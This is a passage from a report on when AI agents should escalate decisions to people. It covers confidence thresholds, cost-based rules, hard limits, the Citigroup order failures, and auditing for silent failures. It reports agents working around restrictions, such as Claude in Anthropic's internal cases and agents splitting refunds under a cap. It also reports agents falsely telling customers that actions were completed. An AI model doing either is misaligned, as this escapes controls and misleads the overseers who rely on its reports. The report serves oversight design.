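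Li and colleagues found that the newer GPT-6 Astra did better on their two sets of comparison questions, where only 3.5% and 2.0% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong. But those answers included 41% of its errors on the first set, and escalating only answers below 0.9 would miss all of them. On general prose with no source text to check against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 had average confidence between 0.91 and 0.96 but were right only about 55% of the time. This would have been hard to predict from their scores on the other tasks.

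### Letting the model decide

A company can also tell the agent to escalate when it is unsure, without using a confidence score. The agent then applies a threshold that nobody chose. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set out to measure these hidden thresholds in eight models from four families.

The models had to predict real human decisions. The four main datasets cover whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. A fifth dataset, used as a side check, covers whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the time on that dataset, which seems reasonable for questions with no agreed answer.

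Each test took two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario, gave a one-sentence reason and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The scenario normally included an accuracy signal, a sentence reporting how well a simple rule predicts such cases. For example, the signal might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The experimenters could use the signal to vary the evidence the model had about its own accuracy and measure how often it escalated.

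All eight models escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose. To compare them, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. A model with a low threshold acts even when it is likely to be wrong, while a model with a high threshold escalates even when it is probably right.

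| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91%; mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92%; 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85%; Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line still predicts escalation more than half the time when the signal indicates perfect accuracy. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that switched from nano to mini to get better predictions would also get an agent that escalates much less, even with the same instructions.

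None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't mention any costs. But if an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%, and most of the models are far from it.

The experimenters then removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had when the signal was 90%, they took its self-estimate to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, at 80% estimated and 78% actual, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons other than doubt, and some of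 the escalation curves were quite uneven.

The remedies were designed for the 4-to-1 cost ratio. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when accuracy for that type of case was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

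Extra reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because it improved the predictions but also made the model escalate less. Stating the costs helped Qwen only when combined with extra reasoning. Even with the best combination, about one decision in eight was wrong. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. At cost ratios from 2 to 50, the trained model made the correct choice almost every time, including on the film data, which was not used in training. Without the signal, it was correct about 84% of the time on the hotel and loan data.

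That gap matters because a refund request doesn't come with an estimate of how likely the agent is to handle it correctly. When the prompt includes that estimate, the model only has to do a short calculation. Without it, the fine-tuned model followed the same steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The 84% also makes the model look better than it is. The training taught it how to use p, but not how to estimate it. At a ratio of 50 to 1 the threshold is 98%, so any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to escalation, which is nearly always correct. At 4 to 1 the threshold is 75%, so the estimate has to be good, and there the model was correct only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

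A company can base part of the confidence score on its own records. If refunds for missing boxes have been right 97% of the time when there is a delivery scan and 80% of the time when there isn't, the system can look up the rate for each new case. The code that looks up the rate may as well also decide whether to escalate.

GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5 and the others are well behind the models of late 2026, so their particular thresholds are mostly of historical interest. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra show that overconfidence was still present in September 2026, but they measured confidence and not the choice to escalate, so they can't show whether newer models have more sensible thresholds. To repeat the two-turn test on the model it plans to use, a company would need a few hundred past cases with known answers.

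### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A score can be useful without being a true probability. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. The usual default threshold of 0.50 would catch none of the failures, while a threshold of 0.30 would catch all of them with no false alarms. A company needs a set of labelled cases to choose the threshold.

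This approach is called selective prediction. The company tracks the share of cases the system handles and the error rate among them. In Islam's test, with a target of 95% correct, the system handled about 58% to 60% of the bank messages without a person.

A threshold lowered until the error rate in one sample just reaches the target may have passed by luck, and can easily fail on the next sample. Li and colleagues used JEV as a first judge that passed doubtful cases to GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labelled cases, choosing the threshold from the observed accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy instead cut that risk to about 5%.

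Kotte gives a precise version of this caution. A threshold passes if:

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) ≤ target

Here n is the number of labelled cases above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 10% and 500 cases, the safety margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. With 2,000 cases, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points. A formula that accounts for how much the errors vary needs a margin of only about 3.5 points if 4% of 500 cases are wrong. The search starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails, which keeps repeated testing from weakening the guarantee.

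The result is a guarantee that, with 90% probability, the true error rate among automated cases is no higher than the target. This holds even if the score is badly calibrated, though a poor score means more cases go to people. But the guarantee applies only to the average across all automated cases, so large refunds could be wrong far more often than small ones while the overall error rate still meets the target.

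Conformal risk control is the general name for methods that tune a threshold on labelled data to keep a chosen kind of loss under a limit. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, uses it to limit harmful actions. It automates as many cases as it can while:

(harmful automated actions in the sample + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

In this formula, n counts every labelled case, including those the agent would escalate. The added 1 allows for the next case being harmful. With 999 labelled cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions. The guarantee is that, on average, harmful automated actions make up no more than 1% of all cases. The error rate among the cases the agent handles can be higher. If it handles 100 of 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong, the errors are 1% of all cases but 10% of those it handled. Kotte's version limits the error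 rate among handled cases, so a manager should ask which rate a supplier is quoting.

When an agent makes many errors, no method can meet a low error target without escalating many cases. Kotte shows that if the agent is wrong on a share μ of all cases, and the target error rate among the cases it keeps is α, it must escalate at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of all cases. Suppose the agent gets 20% of refunds wrong and the target is 5%. Then at least 15.8% must go to a person, even if the confidence score identifies errors perfectly. Out of 1,000 refunds, the system escalates 158 of the 200 wrong ones, which leaves 42 errors among the other 842, or about 5%.

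Real confidence scores are far from perfect. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports how often a related method could act on its own. On medical exam questions, the method had no valid threshold for a 5% or 10% error target, and at a 15% target it acted on 29% of cases. On questions about financial reports, it acted on 46% at a 15% target and 93% at 30%. On school maths problems, which were easier, it acted on 72% at a 5% target. In Kotte's own tests, the best method could guarantee error targets below 20% in only 80 of 716 combinations, though the six open-weight models tested were older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

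An error target also doesn't minimise cost. Suppose the supplier automates 900 easy refunds, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 hard ones, of which 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. Yet the supplier can expect to lose $18 on each hard refund it automates, and reviewing one would cost $6. A target suits a company that has promised a regulator or a client a certain error rate. The cost-based threshold is better for keeping costs down if the scores are calibrated.

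### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that the labelled cases and the future ones could be shuffled together without anyone noticing. Ordinary changes can break this assumption. The supplier might label refunds from cafés in spring and start selling to hospitals in summer, or switch to a new version of the model. Customers might learn which complaints get paid without questions. The formula would still produce the same threshold, but the guaranteed error rate would no longer apply.

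Kotte tested this by choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in did no better at any of the seven adjustment speeds tried, but it helped when the cases changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4%.

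Labelling new cases works better, but it may leave the agent with less to do. Li and colleagues tried their method on two new kinds of task, where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. With 100 new labels for each kind of task, the combined system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it had to escalate 74% of cases, compared with 31% in their earlier test.

Kotte also tested a monitor that received the correct answer to every case, including those the agent had handled alone. It correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, and on data where the target was achievable, it still let the agent act on 65% to 97% of cases. For refunds, that feedback would require someone to check every payment after it went out, so in practice a company would have to audit a sample instead.

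## Fixed limits on amounts, volumes and actions

A fixed limit still works when the agent's confidence score is wrong, whereas a confidence threshold fails, because the limit doesn't use the score. If the supplier caps refunds at $500, the system stops a $600 refund whether the agent's confidence is 60% or 99.9%. Fixed limits can apply to the size of one action, the total per day or per customer, the number of actions per hour, how far an action is from normal, or the type of action.

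Any of these can be a soft limit or a hard one. Soft limits suit human clerks fairly well, because a clerk who sees the warning "this is four times the usual refund" may stop and recheck the invoice, but an agent may carry on. For agents, it is safer to replace the soft limit with an escalation threshold and keep a hard limit above it. For example, refunds over $500 might go to a person, and no person or agent in customer service could issue one over $5,000.

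### Ten refunds of $400

A limit on single refunds doesn't take earlier refunds into account. Suppose a customer reports ten shortages in one day and claims $400 for each. Every refund is under the $500 limit, so the agent can pay out $4,000 without a person reviewing any of it. Refunds can also get around the limit without fraud. If the system refuses an $800 refund, the agent may split it into two of $400 to get the customer the money.

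A cumulative limit applies to the total of the refunds. With a limit of $1,000 per customer per day, the first two refunds bring the total to $800. The third would bring it to $1,200, so the system escalates that refund, and the supplier has paid $800 instead of $4,000.

The result depends on whose refunds the system adds together. The table shows how much the agent pays out before a limit stops it when the ten claims come from one customer, from ten customer accounts that share a bank account, or from ten unrelated customers.

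| Limit | One customer | Ten accounts, one bank account | Ten unrelated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per refund | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $1,000 per customer per day | $800 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $1,000 per bank account per day | $800 | $800 | $4,000 |
| $3,000 per day in total | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |

The overall daily limit works against every pattern, but it also stops legitimate refunds when many are due on the same day. If a van breaks down and thirty cafés each lose $180 worth of boxes, the seventeenth refund goes to a person.

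The period a limit covers also matters. If the limit applies per calendar day, a customer can collect $800 just before midnight and another $800 just after. Applying it to the previous 24 hours instead prevents this. A customer could still collect $800 a day for 30 days, or $24,000 in total, so the supplier might add a limit of $2,000 per customer over 30 days, which would stop the sixth refund.

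When several agents can compensate the same customer, the total has to include compensation from all of them. For the café's short delivery, a limit of $180 on all compensation would stop a second agent from compensating the owner again. The agents also need to share one running total that updates before any money moves. Otherwise two agents can check the total at the same time, see that the customer has received $600, and each pay $400.

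A company can calculate the limit for a single refund from the costs of error and review. The cumulative limit is more of a judgement about how much the company is willing to lose before a person checks the refunds.

### Rates and normal ranges

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Without a cumulative limit, the most a faulty agent can lose before anyone notices is:

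amount limit × rate limit × time to detection

If an agent issues 20 wrongful refunds an hour at $500 each and the problem takes three hours to detect, the loss is $30,000, and halving the refund amount, the hourly rate or the detection time would halve that loss.

Software can repeat a mistake very quickly. In May 2021, an automated trading system at the London trading arm of the US bank Citigroup began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the firm, reports that the system had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff cancelled the original one. Months earlier, technology staff had switched off a check that another system already performed, and a software bug had switched off three more along with it, including the one for duplicate orders. The firm's own monitoring did not detect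 the problem, because disabled checks send no alerts, and the exchange spotted it instead. A rate limit is therefore more useful if it runs in a separate system from the one it restrains.

A limit can also compare an action with what is normal. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Similarly, if the supplier usually reorders about 400 boxes of cups a week, the system could escalate any order above 800, which would catch an order for 4,000 caused by a made-up stock figure. This kind of limit also adapts to customers of different sizes, so a hospital's ordinary order isn't escalated for exceeding a limit meant for cafés.

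A limit based on the median also adapts to gradual mistakes. If the system recalculates the median from recent weeks and the agent orders 10% more each week, no single order comes near twice the median, but after eight weeks the orders have more than doubled. A fixed ceiling on the weekly order would eventually stop this. New customers also need a fixed ceiling because they have no normal range yet.

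### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

A year after the runaway orders, the same firm's limits failed on a much larger scale, in a case that did not involve AI. A trader mistyped an order, and an automated system began to carry it out.

The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. This created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator.

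The trader checked the size, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, that gave −58,000,000, which looked like a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a single pop-up box listed 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of them as hard-limit warnings and the rest as soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override without scrolling down. One soft limit, set at $100 million, applied to the basket's total value. Because the price data was missing, its warning showed only that the system couldn't find the total, and according to the PRA it was at the bottom of the list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

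The FCA traces the basket through the firm's systems:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused some orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system began executing orders, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
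| No control suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about $100 million a minute, before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. A leading European share index fell just over 4% in the first five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

The biggest gap was that the London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concludes that this limit would have cancelled the whole basket if it had been extended to London.

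The main hard limit in London applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. At that limit, 349 orders just under $2 billion would add up to nearly $700 billion. This is the same weakness as with the ten $400 refunds. Three days later the firm cut the limit to $250 million, and the following week it added a $4 billion limit on baskets. The basket limit restricts the total more, because 349 orders of $250 million would still come to $87 billion.

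Even a $4 billion limit is 69 times the intended order of $58 million. If a trader typed one extra zero and entered $580 million, the new hard limits would probably let the order through, leaving only a soft warning. But a much lower limit might block real business. That same morning, for example, the trader expected the firm's records to show a position of about $1.1 billion from a client's trade.

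A limit relative to normal trading volume would have worked better than the $2 billion one. The firm already blocked orders sent directly to an exchange if they exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily trading volume, but it didn't apply this rule to orders that went through its trading algorithms, as this basket did. The FCA says the rule would have blocked all the orders, whereas the dollar and share-count limits together blocked 58.

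Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. The firm had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and didn't review it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The firm put the limit back to 5% within days. An expiry date on the looser limit would have forced someone to reconsider it during those two years.

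Limits on the rate of messages seem to have caused most of the suspensions, since the PRA counts 234 alerts of that kind. These limits took effect only after trading had begun, and by the end the firm had sold at least some shares in 283 of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm.

These suspensions should have brought a person in. One monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team emailed about the incident at 09:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The team that normally watched the firm's own trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. The covering desk didn't act on 284 further alerts, one for each order above $25 million. While the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other desks and read the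 newswires to find out why.

The trader found the mistake about 15 minutes after entering the order, while checking a junior colleague's booking in another system. The position there was $800 million in the wrong direction and growing.

The firm's internal auditors had already reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The PRA also found that, in a different system, traders had changed a maximum order size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, which they hadn't known they needed. The firm tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. A company with AI agents can run such an end-to-end test cheaply by sending an absurd refund or purchase order through a full copy of its systems and seeing where it stops.

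### Limits outside the model

The supplier could put its $500 limit in the agent's instructions or build it into the payment system. The model has to apply an instruction correctly every time, even when customers argue against it, while the payment system only has to compare the amount with the limit. IMDA recommends rules built into the system over instructions, particularly for riskier actions. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions.

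When the payment system enforces the limit, the agent can only request a refund, giving the order number, the amount and the destination. The payment system adds that amount to what the customer has already received, compares the total with the limits, and then pays, refuses or opens a case for a person. This works only if every route to the money goes through the same check. An agent that also has an administrator's login, or a tool that issues credit notes without the check, can bypass the limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

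In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, takes this separation quite far. It uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware that the agent doesn't control checks every action against the ceiling and the agent's other permissions, and blocks and logs anything outside them. Because someone resets the ceiling every month, it can't become outdated the way Citigroup's price limit did. The ceiling alone wouldn't catch a payroll that sends the right total to the wrong people, and the case study gives no figures on how many bad payments the system has stopped.

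The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own limits. Citigroup's 985 changes suggest that staff who find the limits inconvenient shouldn't be able to change them either. IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, a team leader who can approve refunds up to $1,000 couldn't authorise an agent to pay $5,000.

It still makes sense to mention the limit in the instructions. Otherwise, the agent may promise the café owner a $600 payment that the payment system then blocks.

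### Actions that always need approval

For some actions a company may want a person's approval whatever the amount. IMDA suggests four groups:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or anything that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.
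- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA recommends blocking an agent by default when it tries a new action that no approval policy covers. This is safer than relying on a list of forbidden actions, which leaves out any action its writers did not anticipate.

IMDA presents the second group as examples. Applied literally, they would stop most customer service agents from working, since these agents send messages and make payments all day. One of IMDA's levels of human involvement requires approval only for payments above a set amount. AWS's baseline is stricter. It lets agents read data freely but requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes, and tighter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external communications. A company that followed this for every $20 refund would probably get the rubber-stamping that AWS warns about.

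A more practical approach is to make actions easier to undo. If the supplier credits the café's account instead of sending money, it can correct a mistake on the next invoice. It can also hold bank transfers for an hour, or order stock from a manufacturer that accepts cancellations until the goods ship. The agent can then do more alone and needs approval mainly for actions that stay irreversible, such as a transfer to a new bank account. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to reverse because of its consequences, for instance when it commits the company to a contract or sale.

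Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, with regular audits of a sample. For 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos counts password resets among the harmless, reversible requests. This seems generous, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back doesn't undo what the impostor did in the meantime.

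### Combining fixed limits with confidence

Fixed limits are crude because they ignore how likely the agent is to be right. A $500 limit escalates a $510 refund that the agent is almost certain to get right, but lets the agent issue a $490 refund when its decision is little better than a guess. If the confidence scores were perfectly calibrated and the costs known, the cost-based threshold would do better on average.

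A limit this crude can still cost quite little. Suppose 40 refunds a week exceed $500, with an average of $700, and the agent is right on 99% of them. Reviewing them all at $8 each costs $320. If the reviewers catch every mistake, they save $280, so the limit costs the supplier $40 a week on average. In return, reviewers can catch the extra mistakes if the agent's accuracy on large refunds drops well below 99% and its scores don't reflect the drop.

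A system can combine these checks by first checking whether the type of action always needs approval, then applying the fixed limits, then checking confidence. The table shows the cost-based rule with a review cost of $8, assuming a wrong refund can never be recovered.

| Refund | Confidence needed to act alone |
|---|---|
| $50 | 84% |
| $200 | 96% |
| $500 | 98.4% |
| Over $500 | A person always decides |

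A doubtful $180 refund that the agent scores at 70% confidence is below every fixed limit, so only the confidence check will stop it. If a fault makes the agent score everything at 99%, the confidence check lets through every refund up to $500, and only the cumulative limits cap the loss.

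## Silent failures and how they are found

Cumulative limits cap what a faulty agent can lose in a day, but a failure that stays below them can continue for weeks. The loss is:

cases per day × error rate × loss per error × days to detection

Suppose a large retailer's agent handles 10,000 cases a day, a fault makes 1% of them wrong, and each error costs $40. The retailer loses $4,000 a day, which is easy to overlook in a business of that size. If nobody notices the fault for 14 days, the loss is $56,000. Until someone notices it, nobody can act to reduce the daily caseload, the error rate or the cost per error.

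### How a failure passes every trigger

An agent may be confident and wrong. This can happen because the model is overconfident, or because it makes an early mistake and then carries out the later steps correctly. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that confused a client with a near-duplicate record, fetched the wrong client's profile and applied the usual risk rules to it. Every step passed its own check, and the mistake went unnoticed for several days. A refund agent could similarly confuse two cafés that share a name.

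Pandey also simulated this pattern. The first of five steps had a confidence of 31%, but the average over all five was 76%. Checking the lowest score instead of the average would have caught the simulated mistake but not the real one, because the first step there had high confidence too.

Limits on amounts don't catch small errors, such as refunds that are each $6 too high. An action, such as refunding goods returned after the deadline, can also break company policy without exceeding any limit. If the payment system accepts it, the agent gets no error message that would make it stop. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this kind of failure more dangerous than one that produces an error. Ordinary code can block such actions if the rule depends on facts in the system, such as the return date, but not if it depends on something the system doesn't record, such as whether the customer dropped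 the box.

Sometimes a failure stays hidden because the company tracks the wrong metric. An agent that refunds everyone will close its conversations quickly and probably earn excellent satisfaction scores. Benchmarks can also miss failures. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline tasks that GPT-5 had passed but that an AI judge had flagged for breaking procedure, and found that 30 of the flags were justified. The violations included offers of compensation that the policy didn't allow.

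The alert may also be broken, as at Citigroup, where the disabled checks sent no alerts. Or it may work but receive bad data. Pandey describes a profile service that timed out and returned old or default values in a valid format, with some important fields missing. The next step treated the data as complete and wrongly approved some requests, while the logs showed no failure. A trigger that only checks whether the service responded wouldn't fire here.

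### Two cases reported by CNBC

In March 2026 CNBC reported two failures of this kind, as summarised by the South Korean outlet DigitalToday. At a drinks maker, an AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. In the other case, an AI customer service agent approved refunds outside the company's policy. Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, described the refund case and blamed unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not a technical defect.

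The evidence is anecdotal. The companies are unnamed, retellings differ in detail, and DigitalToday doesn't report how long either failure lasted or how much the refunds cost. Both stories are plausible, though, and a simple check would probably have helped in each case. A count of finished stock would have exposed the surplus regardless of how the system read the labels. Comparing a few dozen refunds with the written policy would probably have shown that the agent wasn't following it.

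### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents silent failures in far more detail, but in a much smaller system: Wu's own personal assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over chat apps. In eight weeks it had 22 silent failures, which went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days.

The 13-hour failure began when the agent wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was using the file for notes, but the software reserved it for a control signal. The note made the model answer every message with a short acknowledgement code, which another component removed before sending. The user received no replies, although every component was working as designed.

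In the 60-day failure, the operating system blocked backups to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

Some failures produced convincing false reports, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" errors. One nightly job looked for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the results should have gone. The job then asked a language model to find themes in these messages. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as an ordinary digest. A crash would have been better because it would have alerted the user to the problem. The most important fix was a single change that kept error messages out of the data.

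People found about 70% of the incidents by looking at the output and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks (which test whether it follows its declared rules) showed no problem during most of the incidents. The study's design exaggerates this contrast, because a failure that a test caught immediately didn't count as silent. Even so, Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read what the assistant sends.

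Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see how useful the governance checks were. The checks in place at the time could have prevented none of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. In 12 cases, the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. A company's triggers will probably work much the same way, mostly stopping failures it has already had or imagined.

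All of this comes from one assistant with one owner, and Wu acknowledges that the owner may be unusually attentive. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents themselves, and Claude also drafted the paper. The study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so the longest may have lasted more than 60 days. The 70% figure is unlikely to hold for a company whose agent has 10,000 conversations a day, since nobody reads them all.

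### How much standard metrics detect

The broader figures are weaker than they look. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. Bajaj also cites Pandey's finding that no standard metric detects more than two of seven types of failure in working agents.

That finding comes from a table of what each metric would detect, which seems to rest on Pandey's own judgement. In the table, even the best metric, accuracy, only partly detects two of the seven failures. It might eventually reveal an early mistake that spreads through later steps, or a drop in quality when an overloaded system takes shortcuts. ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare an output with a reference text, detect none of the seven. This is unsurprising, since they are poorly suited to catching an error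 such as a wrong refund.

Bajaj also cites, as empirical data, a case from Pandey's paper in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs collapsed. The case is a simulation that deliberately held accuracy in that range. It illustrates how accuracy can stay steady during a failure, but doesn't show how often that happens. Pandey also labelled incidents for Bajaj's study, as Bajaj discloses, so the two papers aren't fully independent. Still, average accuracy can hide failures, since 100 more errors in 10,000 cases lower it by only one percentage point.

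### Auditing the cases the agent kept

The most direct way to find missed escalations is to have a person check a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone. If a share e of these cases is wrong and the auditor recognises a share r of the errors, the chance that n cases reveal at least one error is:

1 − (1 − e × r)ⁿ

If 1% of cases are wrong and the auditor recognises every error, checking 300 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The table shows the exact sample size needed for a 95% chance.

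| Share of cases that are wrong | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Checking 300 cases at $6 each costs $1,800, less than the retailer loses in half a day. An auditor who checks 50 cases a day finds the first error after two days on average and reaches 300 cases after six days, by which time the fault has cost $24,000.

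A single error proves little if the agent always makes a few. A retailer that accepts a 1% error rate should expect about three errors in every 300 cases, but it needs to notice a rise to nine. It helps if the auditor records the cause of each error, because three errors with the same cause are more worrying than three unrelated ones.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find a fault that affects a small group. Suppose business customers make up 2% of the retailer's cases and half of those cases go wrong. The fault then affects 1% of all cases, so an auditor would need about 300 random checks to find it, but only five if they checked business customers alone. Including a few cases from every customer group and type of action is therefore worthwhile.

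*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect of checking unflagged cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target if the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 if it caught all of them. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised these numbers to 25 and 27, and made the results depend less on how many errors the AI caught.

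All of this depends on auditors recognising an error when they see one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available checks. The participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem. They readily spotted a fault when a check visibly failed, but an auditor looking for silent failures has no failed check to go on.

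A better display may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a redesigned view of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Auditors might do better to work out the right refund from the original documents before looking at the agent's answer.

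### Comparing with an independent record

Reconciliation compares what the agent reported with a record that the agent didn't write, such as a bank statement or a stock count. Each night, a retailer can match every refund the agent reported with a payment, and every payment with an approved refund. Any refund or payment without a match goes to a person.

Agents quite often report work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations by models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had completed an action when the database didn't match. That is about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, it happened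 in only 3% of failures. Telecom was the only setting of that kind, so the difference may have other causes.

Asking another AI model to read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. None of the five judge models Advani tested on these conversations scored an AUROC above 0.65, because they tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but looking up the refund in the payment records would be better than either method.

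Reconciliation can't show whether a refund was justified, since a payment that breaks policy still matches the bank statement. The records being compared also have to be independent. If the agent writes both the refund report and the ledger entry, a match between them proves very little. Bajaj gives the example of Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, whose false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Those relying on the system had treated its output as the truth. Bajaj counts this as an AI failure, but Horizon was ordinary accounting software.

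### Control charts and low escalation rates

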